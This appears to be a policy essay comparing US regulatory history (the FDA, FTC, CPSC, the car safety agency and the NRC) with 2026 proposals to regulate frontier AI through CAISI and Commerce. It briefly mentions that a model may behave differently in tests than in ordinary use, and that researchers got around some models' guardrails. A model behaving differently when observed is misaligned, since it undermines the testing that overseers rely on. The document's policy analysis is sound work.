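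By 1962 the FDA had 24 years of experience with new drug applications, and one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, had become a national heroine. In other ways the agency was a doubtful choice. It had few doctors to review applications, and Senator Kefauver's hearings revealed in 1960 that Henry Welch, who ran its antibiotics division, had made $287,000 from medical journals that depended on drug company money. But the FDA held the files on every new drug since 1938, and no other agency could have taken over the work without them.

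### Carpenter's argument about reputation

Carpenter thinks the FDA owes much of its power to its reputation. Carpenter (2007), an early draft of *Reputation and Power*, starts from the odd fact that the FDA has fewer resources than most other agencies but can keep a product off the market altogether. Most regulators can act against a product only once it is on the market.

He describes two images of the FDA that support this power. The public sees an agency that protects patients and gets the science right, while drug companies and doctors see a police officer they would be unwise to cross. Firms and investors therefore respond to the agency's hints as well as its orders. Whittington, writing for the Reason Foundation, gives the example of the biotechnology company Genentech, which lost a quarter of its market value overnight in 1987 on the mere suggestion that an FDA advisory panel had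 doubts about its first big drug.

In Carpenter's account, Congress can safely give a new power to an agency the public trusts, and the agency can use that power to earn more trust. Politicians, companies and doctors have all promoted their own policies by appealing to the FDA's image as a protector, which strengthens that image further. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that people believe the agency "has kept them safe".

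The theory is circular if the best evidence of the FDA's strong reputation is that Congress gave it more power. Carpenter partly avoids this problem by using letters, hearings and press coverage from before the laws passed. But a convenient bill would also have led Congress to the FDA, so it is hard to tell how much the agency's reputation mattered.

By building on the FDA, Congress chose an agency with a reputation to protect, and reviewers also disagree about how that concern affects the agency's decisions. Marginal Revolution's *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* (2010) takes the theory to imply that the FDA will be too strict at some times and too lax at others. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a hostile review, predicts mostly delay, because regulators win their colleagues' esteem by refusing products that might do harm.

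The dispute over drug advertising is a better test of the theory, because there the FDA had a rival.

### The fight over advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency that Congress created in 1914, already policed advertising as a form of unfair competition. Cavers thought its record was poor. The FTC could only order an advertiser to stop, and an advertiser who ignored the order faced a court order to stop. In 1931 the Supreme Court had ruled that the commission also needed to show harm to competition. The FTC had fewer scientists than the FDA, and it often allowed advertisements to make claims that the FDA had forced off the labels of the same products.

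The FTC already had staff reviewing advertisements. Hoge, in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation*, reports that they examined more than two million advertisements in the four years to June 1938. In the last of those years they read an average of 2,905 pages of radio script every working day, and nearly a third of their work concerned drugs. Hoge was a lawyer for the patent-medicine makers, who wanted the FTC to keep the job.

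Most of the industry had the same preference at first. But as Copeland softened his bill, more of the leading advertisers and publishers decided that only the FDA could control the worst offenders. Cavers thinks the dispute might never have reached a crisis if the FTC had not been so determined to keep its jurisdiction.

On the evening of 20 June 1936, Copeland offered a compromise that gave the FDA authority only over advertising that affected health. A Tennessee congressman asked the House whether it was "going to turn this over to Tugwell for enforcement" or leave it with the FTC and its former House members. Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, complained that in his 23 years in Congress, nobody had lobbied harder on any bill than the FTC's commissioners had on this one. The House rejected the compromise by a wide margin.

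The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide did not persuade the House to let the FDA regulate drug advertising. In January 1938, three months after the search for the elixir began, the House voted 107 to 10 for a bill that gave the FTC special powers over food, drug and cosmetic advertising. The FDA's supporters tried to add civil penalties of up to $3,000, or $5,000 where the product was dangerous. The bill's sponsor opposed the penalties after consulting the FTC, which did not want to enforce what it regarded as a criminal statute. In March Copeland admitted that the House would never give the FDA control of drug advertising.

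The FDA's reputation was probably higher that winter than it had ever been. This helped the agency win a new power that no other agency held, but it was not enough to take an existing power from the FTC. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress moved oversight of prescription-drug advertising to the FDA but left over-the-counter advertising with the FTC. As a result, the FDA still oversees the label on a packet of headache pills, while the FTC oversees the television commercial.

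### Moves between departments

Many members of Congress disliked giving more power to Tugwell's department. In June 1940, President Roosevelt moved the FDA from that department to the Federal Security Agency, a new body for health, education and social security. He used a reorganisation plan, which took effect unless Congress voted it down. Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) shows that the Department of Agriculture kept only the FDA's duties under the Naval Stores Act, a law about turpentine and rosin.

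In 1953 President Eisenhower turned the Federal Security Agency, which included the FDA, into the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). His message to Congress, in *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1953*, presented this as a change of status for the whole group of agencies. The FDA traces its origins to the Patent Office of 1839 and had moved several times before it had any regulatory powers.

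Neither move changed what the FDA could demand from a drug company. Its laws, staff and unfinished cases moved with it, and Walter Campbell, who had been its chief in 1933, stayed on after 1940. The first move took the FDA away from a Secretary who also had to look after farmers. But farm interests kept some influence because, as an opinion piece in Agri-Pulse points out, the congressional subcommittees on agriculture continued to control the FDA's budget.

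A health department can also interfere with an agency it oversees. Around 1990, a panel led by Charles Edwards, a former FDA commissioner, reviewed the FDA. According to the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, one adviser complained that the department at least delayed FDA regulations and at worst brought politics into scientific decisions. He wanted Congress to make the FDA independent, like the FTC.

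### The 1972 proposal

The Senate had tried something similar in 1972, with a bill that grew out of the work of a national commission on product safety. A senator summarised the commission's findings at a U.S. Senate hearing in 1970, saying that accidents connected with consumer products injured 20 million Americans a year, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000. Kelman (1974) explains in *Regulation by the numbers* that only a few household products had any federal safety rules, under separate laws on items such as flammable fabrics, refrigerator doors and toys. Several agencies shared the enforcement.

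The national commission recommended a new independent agency. In February 1971 President Nixon proposed strengthening an existing department instead, by giving the new powers to the Secretary of HEW. The Senate's bill, S. 3419, went further than the commission and would also have moved the FDA's work on the safety of food, drugs and cosmetics to the new agency. Consumer advocates favoured this because they thought HEW was too friendly to the drug industry, and they accused drug companies of lobbying the House to keep the FDA where it was.

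The administration meanwhile asked Congress to raise the FDA's annual budget from $110 million to $188 million. *Fact Book-1972* (1972), a partisan Democratic document, describes the request as an attempt to head off more fundamental reform. The administration may have had other motives, but threatening to take away an agency's work may be an effective way to get it more money.

The plan to absorb the FDA also made the bill harder to pass. The Senate Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *Consumer safety act of 1972* (1972), included minority views, and two other committees then held their own hearings. The House passed its version in September by 319 votes to 50, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. That version left the FDA in HEW, and so did the final law.

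The final law created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to regulate almost all consumer products except cars, cosmetics, drugs, food and cigarettes. The new commission took over the FDA's duties on household poisons and dangerous toys. Nixon signed the bill, but in *Omnibus Bill Signing* (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1972) he objected to language that weakened the president's control of the budget. The Act required the commission to send its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time.

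The CPSC opened on 14 May 1973, more than six months after Congress created it. In 1976 it issued its first safety standard under the new Act, which covered swimming-pool slides. A federal appeals court set aside parts of the standard two years later. *Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes the agency's slow start to a small budget.

Independence has not kept the commission out of politics either. In 2025 President Trump dismissed three of its commissioners, although the Act allowed removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Fourth Circuit ruled in the commissioners' favour, but that July the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the case continued. The National Consumers League had organised 158 advocates against a plan to abolish the commission and transfer its work to the Department of Health and Human Services. The plan resembled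 Nixon's 1971 proposal, since that department is HEW's successor.

### Car safety, where there was no regulator

In the mid-1960s almost 50,000 Americans a year died in traffic accidents, but Congress had no existing regulator of the car industry to strengthen. No federal agency had general authority over how companies designed cars. The Department of Commerce paid for highways and had minor powers over brake fluid and seat belts, and the General Services Administration set standards only for the cars the government bought.

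Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that summer without a vote against it in either house, though it left out the criminal penalties that some senators wanted. President Johnson signed it in September.

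The Act set up a new safety agency in the Department of Commerce. The agency moved to the new Department of Transportation in 1967 and took its present name, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in 1970. Its first head was William Haddon, a physician who had studied road accidents.

Congress gave this new agency until 31 January 1967 to issue its first standards, and it met the deadline with about twenty. It could work so fast because the Act required it to start from existing standards, such as those that engineers and government buyers used.

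New kinds of requirements took much longer. The agency first proposed automatic crash protection, such as airbags, in 1969. Carmakers challenged its rules in court, and in 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled one before it took effect. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that officials had not justified the cancellation. Congress later required airbags in all new cars built from September 1997.

A new agency need not have strong powers. Congress gave the existing FDA the power to review drugs before they are sold, but the new regulator it created for car safety relied on enforcement after sale. Car companies certify that their own models meet the standards, and the agency tests cars already on the market and can require a recall.

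### Nuclear power, where the regulator was also a promoter

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had plenty of expertise. It ran national laboratories, made nuclear weapons and employed many of the country's best reactor specialists. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to both encourage a private nuclear industry and regulate its safety.

The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the AEC allowed a company to start building an experimental reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had said there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory staff from its development staff, but the same commissioners still ran both. At hearings in 1972 on the emergency cooling of reactors, some of the AEC's own scientists contradicted its assurances.

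Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and another new agency took over research and development. Concern about safety was part of the reason, but the White House also wanted a single agency for energy research after the oil embargo of 1973.

The NRC opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and licences, so it could start work at once. But after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found traces of the AEC's promotional attitude in the way the NRC regulated. Splitting an agency can remove a conflict of interest from the law before it changes how the staff work.

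Vaccines had a similar problem, because the National Institutes of Health both researched and licensed them. In 1955 it licensed the new polio vaccine within hours of the announcement that a large trial had succeeded. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus, and ten people died. Haste and poor testing methods were more direct causes than the agency's double role, but the arrangement continued to draw criticism. In 1972 the government solved the problem without creating a new agency, by moving vaccine licensing to the FDA.

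### The two routes compared

The table compares agency strengthening at the FDA with agency creation for cars, household products and nuclear power.

| | Strengthening the FDA | Creating a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | New-drug review applied from the day of signing in 1938, but the review of pre-1962 drugs took decades | The car agency issued standards in under five months; the CPSC took more than three years to issue its first |
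| Expertise | It had chemists and inspectors in 1937 and drug reviewers by 1962, but needed outside panels to judge old drugs | The car agency borrowed existing standards; the NRC took over the AEC's staff |
| Inherited legal tools | It kept seizure and prosecution from 1906, and Congress added to them | The car agency had to test its powers in court; the NRC inherited rules and licences |
| Conflict of missions | The Secretary of Agriculture also served farmers until 1940 | The NRC lost the duty to promote nuclear power, but kept some of the attitude |
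| Gaps in jurisdiction | The FTC kept all drug advertising until 1962, and still has over-the-counter advertising | The CPSC covered many products that no agency had regulated |
| Influence of industry | Industry lawyers negotiated the June 1962 amendments; Welch earned money from journals that drug companies supported | Criminal penalties stayed out of the 1966 car law; carmakers then fought crash-protection rules in court |
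| Exposure to political control | A Secretary could overrule it, and presidents moved it twice | A new administration cancelled the crash-protection rule in 1981; the president dismissed CPSC commissioners in 2025 |

The last two rows show no clear advantage for either route. Industry lobbied hard in every case, and presidents found ways to control independent commissions as well as agencies inside departments.

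Speed depended less on the agency's age than on how much of the work was already done. The car agency had ready-made standards. The FDA had a bill and a field force in 1938, but in 1962 it had no evidence that thousands of older drugs worked, and its long experience did not help it produce that evidence quickly.

### When each route makes sense

Strengthening an existing agency works best when the agency already regulates the same firms and its staff have skills close to those the new power requires. The FDA's inspectors knew the drug trade, and its chemists could interpret a list of ingredients. The case is stronger if a disaster has created a brief opportunity to legislate and a suitable bill is already before Congress, because a proposal for a new agency also raises the questions of who will run it, where it will sit and what other agencies will lose. In 1972, the Senate met considerable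 resistance over what other agencies would lose.

A new agency makes more sense when nobody regulates the field, as with cars in 1966, or when several agencies each regulate a small part of it, as with household products. It is also worth considering when the existing regulator has a duty to promote the industry. But the FDA's move out of the Department of Agriculture shows that moving an agency can remove some conflicts of interest at much lower cost than creating a new one.

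The choice between strengthening an agency and creating one is also less sharp than it sounds, because new agencies often take over work from existing ones. The CPSC took duties from the FDA, and the NRC was largely the regulatory half of the AEC under a new name. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Homeland Security began mainly as collections of existing offices. Congress can also reverse its choice. It gave the FDA more control over amphetamines and barbiturates in 1965, and three years later that work went to a forerunner of the Drug Enforcement Administration.

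These few cases, all from one country, cannot show whether strengthening an existing agency generally produces better regulation than creating a new one. Congress strengthened the FDA when the FDA was already doing related work, and created a car regulator when no suitable agency existed. Because Congress chose each approach to suit the circumstances, nobody can tell how much of the result came from the approach itself. A fair comparison would need two similar industries, one with a strengthened regulator and one with a new regulator, and these cases include no such pair.

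## Which existing agency could Congress strengthen for AI?

In the autumn of 1937, the FDA already regulated drug companies, employed inspectors who could trace a product, and had a bill waiting in the House. In late 2026, no federal body is in that position for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The government's expert testers have no power over the companies that build these models, and the officials with some power over those companies received it for other purposes.

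### The testing centre at Commerce

The most obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards laboratory in the Department of Commerce. CAISI tests models for abilities that could threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with their developers. It has no power to fine companies, delay releases or make companies hand over models.

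FedScoop reports that Congress has never formally authorised CAISI either, and that it began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older acronym is still common.

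CAISI's appropriation is $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It has also had trouble keeping a leader. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

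Like the FDA of 1937, CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing an untested product. But CAISI also has no enforcement powers or inspectors, whereas the FDA could have goods seized and seek prosecutions, and had 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the elixir.

The difference in funding is less clear-cut. In 1931 Congress gave the FDA about $1.3 million to enforce the 1906 Act, roughly $28 million in today's prices and nearly twice CAISI's budget. The FDA had to cover the whole food and drug trade with that money, whereas only a few companies build frontier models. But CAISI has to compete with those companies for the same small group of experts, much as the FDA competed with drug firms for doctors in 1960.

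The Bureau of Chemistry in 1906 is probably a closer match. It was a scientific office with little enforcement experience when Congress gave it a law to enforce. Congress can strengthen an agency like that, but the agency then has to learn how to regulate.

### Agencies with other powers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive technology and, unlike CAISI, can issue binding orders. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2024. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that in June 2026 the department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

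The letter is a little like the FDA's seizure of the elixir for having the wrong name. In both cases, officials responded to a safety problem with a power that Congress had written for something else. Export law mainly governs which foreigners may have a technology, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe for Americans to use, or for the developer to use internally.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most of the economy. If a developer published a safety policy and then ignored it, the FTC might be able to bring a deception case, but only after the fact and only because the company had made the promise. The commission had about 1,300 staff and $425 million in fiscal 2024, far more than CAISI, but most of its professional staff are lawyers and economists with other work to do. *Senators move to force AI companies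 to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate proposal that would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies.

The Department of Energy has more of the scientific expertise. Its 17 national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and employ people cleared to study nuclear weapons. Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* describes a 2025 bill, backed by Senator Josh Hawley, that would require advanced AI systems to meet safety criteria in a testing programme led by the department before consumers could use them. Under the bill's text, from the U.S. Senate, the Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The programme would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation.

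But the laboratories also develop AI and work with AI companies. If the department had authority over AI developers, it could face the same conflict between promotion and regulation as the old Atomic Energy Commission, whose research half it inherited.

The FDA already reviews some AI. Software meant to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, and by 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Its reviewers therefore have experience evaluating evidence about software, and its budget was about $7 billion in fiscal 2024. But its authority depends on a product's intended use. A general-purpose model that can write code, give legal advice and discuss symptoms is not a medical device just because some people ask it about their health. To regulate frontier models, the FDA would need a new law and a second workforce whose work had little connection to medicine.

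The Department of Homeland Security is another candidate. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the department order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. With several departments in contention, Congress could easily repeat the dispute between the FDA and the FTC that defeated the food and drug bill in 1936.

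### What the administration has done

In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that developers might have to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug companies do at the FDA. President Trump's executive order of 2 June instead set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments, and according to Mills it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that week that the White House was sceptical of putting strict requirements on companies.

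The administration has since become more involved. The export letter to Anthropic came the same month as the order. In October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a task force on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force has 120 days to report, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

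*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also says that a Senate bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If this is right, the government's practice is now much closer to Hassett's comparison than the June order was. But Congress has not written any of it into law, so a later president could drop it.

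### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

The clearest proposal to strengthen an existing body was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. According to Trahan's office, the draft would give CAISI a basis in law, $100 million a year, and permission to pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. CAISI would set voluntary standards, test frontier systems and license private "independent verification organisations" to assess whether the largest developers were adequately controlling catastrophic risks.

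Large developers would also have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits. Companies that failed to comply could face fines and injunctions, but the draft's main safety requirements did not include government approval before release. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, but not those on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

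Obernolte also had a narrower bill, which the House Science Committee advanced in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would put the centre into law and authorise funding for it. Under the bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST.

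In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would give most of the regulatory work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes tiered duties. A developer with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. One with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

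The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, so together they could stop a model for about four and a half months, or longer if the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This power resembles the one in the 1962 drug law to suspend an approved drug that was an "imminent hazard". It is much less like the 1938 review, because the developer could release the model without asking anyone.

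The July bill would have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would have settled the contest between departments in Commerce's favour. It would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, independent auditing or incident reporting. That clause was aimed at laws such as California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act.

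### An office created in one line

An Under Secretary at Commerce would fall between strengthening an existing agency and creating a new one. The office would be new, with new powers and its own head, but Commerce already employs CAISI's testers and the export-control staff, and the office could borrow people from both. In 1966 Congress put its new car safety agency in Commerce too.

How much the office inherited would depend on the details of the law, and the July bill had few. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provided for the office only in a definition, which said that the Secretary shall appoint the Under Secretary. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill authorised no money for the office and gave it no special hiring powers. The bill did not mention CAISI. Unlike other Under Secretaries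 of Commerce, this one would not need Senate confirmation.

The Under Secretary would still have had 180 days to write minimum standards for safety frameworks, rules for licensing the verification organisations, and criteria for when a changed model needs a new report. The car safety agency met a similar deadline in 1967, but it could build on existing standards. The FDA, which had to work out for itself what counted as a well-controlled drug trial, took more than seven years.

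Another weakness was that the Under Secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing than that, the regulator could not bring those models under the law.

The LessWrong post is also pessimistic about CAISI, so its objection is not simply that Congress should have chosen the existing body. A new office would lose months to hiring and organisation, while CAISI would start with a small staff and no permanent head. The June draft was better in this respect because it provided money and hiring powers along with the new duties.

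### The Senate draft and the December bills

Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating their own bill in the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the draft from September. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

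Three stronger proposals were under discussion by early December. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. One is Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which they consider the least prescriptive because it has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

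Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verification organisations to do the testing. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge the verifiers' work, but not a large testing staff of its own.

The SAFE AI Act would have the government do more of the work. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and, according to the Targeted News Service release, a draft text on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also make companies set limits on how fast their models'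 capabilities grow. The bill's new regulator therefore looks like CAISI with legal powers, so this bill comes closer to strengthening an existing agency than the July bill did.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, though the Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. The new-drug section of the 1938 Act took effect the day Roosevelt signed it. The FDA could handle that partly because it already had chemists and inspectors. CAISI may well need some of the 18 months to hire evaluators.

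| Proposal in 2026 | Who would regulate | Could the government block a release? | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan's June draft | CAISI | No general approval requirement; fines and injunctions for violations | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New Under Secretary in Commerce | Yes, by temporary order for an imminent catastrophic risk | Bars new state duties on frontier-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reports |
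| Senate draft, September | Not settled in public | Yes, for certain unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | New regulator in Commerce | Yes, for dangerous models | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce, with major powers for CAISI | Yes, if a model is unacceptably dangerous | Keeps stronger state laws |

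### State laws and the November elections

The sponsors changed their position on state laws substantially. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written in October for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, made the usual case for a single national rule. It argued that a federal law has to override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

Supporters of state laws worry that Congress will replace them with something weaker. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) likewise describes the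 SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". State enforcement also provides a backup if the federal regulator is slow or short of staff. State and local officials helped the FDA search for the elixir in 1937.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, when Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee oversees the department that most of these bills would strengthen. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, published her own plan in October. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) is built on six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms.

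The elections have made a strong bill more likely to reach a vote, but the main obstacles remain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump can also veto a bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. So far, Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three December proposals.

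### For and against building on Commerce

The best argument for Commerce is that it already does related work. CAISI has tested models and knows the developers, and the export bureau has experience with binding licences. The December bills would also put the regulator in Commerce, so Congress could avoid a long fight over where it belongs. Having an agency already chosen mattered in 1937, when legislators could add drug review to a bill that already relied on the FDA.

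The case is weaker on capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that Commerce needs for its AI work. It proposes that the department sponsor a new research centre. The centre could supply expertise, as the National Academy's panels did for the FDA in the 1960s, but officials would still have to make and defend the decisions.

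Commerce also exists largely to promote American business. A Secretary who wants American AI companies to sell more abroad may be reluctant to hold back their newest models, just as the Secretary of Agriculture had to think of farmers when he oversaw the FDA. The White House has also supervised CAISI informally, which suggests that a regulator within Commerce would have little protection from political pressure. An independent commission might not have much more, since the president dismissed consumer safety commissioners in 2025.

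Congress could reduce some of these problems without choosing another department. It could require Senate confirmation for the regulator's head, make the regulator publish its findings, and keep its staff separate from those who promote exports. It would also have to provide the money and hiring powers that the July bill left out. Without them, the Secretary of Commerce could have too few experts to recognise a dangerous model, even with the legal power to stop it.

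## Would approval before release work for AI models?

The MONITOR Act, which would require approval, is the closest to the drug laws of the proposals now in Congress. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, also wants an approval system like the FDA's. Hinton said on a podcast in October that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI companies should have to do at least as much, according to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

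### What approval regulation needs

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and his Harvard colleague Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not meet this definition, because it made developers report some test results but gave officials no veto.

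When a regulator has both powers, each strengthens the other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it can refuse a product that lacks them. Firms test more because the regulator usually wants more evidence than they would need to convince themselves. A drug company also has a reason to behave well between applications, since most of its profit comes from new drugs that it will have to submit later.

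Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this work for drugs, and find that AI meets them poorly.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule, which the firm registers | Developers and customers can alter a model after release, and no agreed measure shows which models are risky |
| Known firms | Patents and costly trials make firms visible | A few large developers lead, but cheaper methods could bring in many small ones, and the company that deploys a model may not have built it |
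| Measurable risks | Doctors know most of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur | Testers may be unable to list the harms, let alone estimate their probability |
| Visible testing | Firms register drugs before human trials, and hospitals and statisticians take part | Developers do much of their testing in private and document it inconsistently |
| Visible development | Insurers rarely pay for unapproved drugs, and police pursue illegal ones | A developer could train a model without announcing it, or move abroad |
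| Supporting institutions | Doctors have professional duties, and the number of firms is manageable | No profession controls how people use models |

Measuring the risks is probably the hardest part. Testers often rely on red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that imagining the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

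Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, firms had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Banks get much closer supervision, from more than 60,000 government examiners, but AI developers have nothing similar. Training a frontier model does take so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice it, which gives regulators one advantage.

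A rejected model is also more dangerous than a rejected drug, because someone could copy the model's weights and use them, while few people would want to steal a failed drug. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for some kinds of training as well as for release.

They conclude that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, not that it is impossible. But the drug industry did not meet many of these conditions in 1938 either. Clinical trials often had no control group, and as late as 1961 the FDA did not know which doctors were testing thalidomide. Regulation helped create the conditions that now make it work. The better reason for caution is that a few animal tests would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous, and nobody has a test that simple for catastrophic AI risks.

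### What has changed since 2024

Federal reporting rules have weakened. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his own order of June 2026 relies on voluntary participation. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that the government had earlier considered 90 days. It adds that the scheme may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks official scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

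The June order also partly addresses the problem of defining the product. It covers models based on how well they can hack, not on their size, and officials measure that ability with classified tests. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency had 60 days to act. Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) reported in late July that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the tests were any good.

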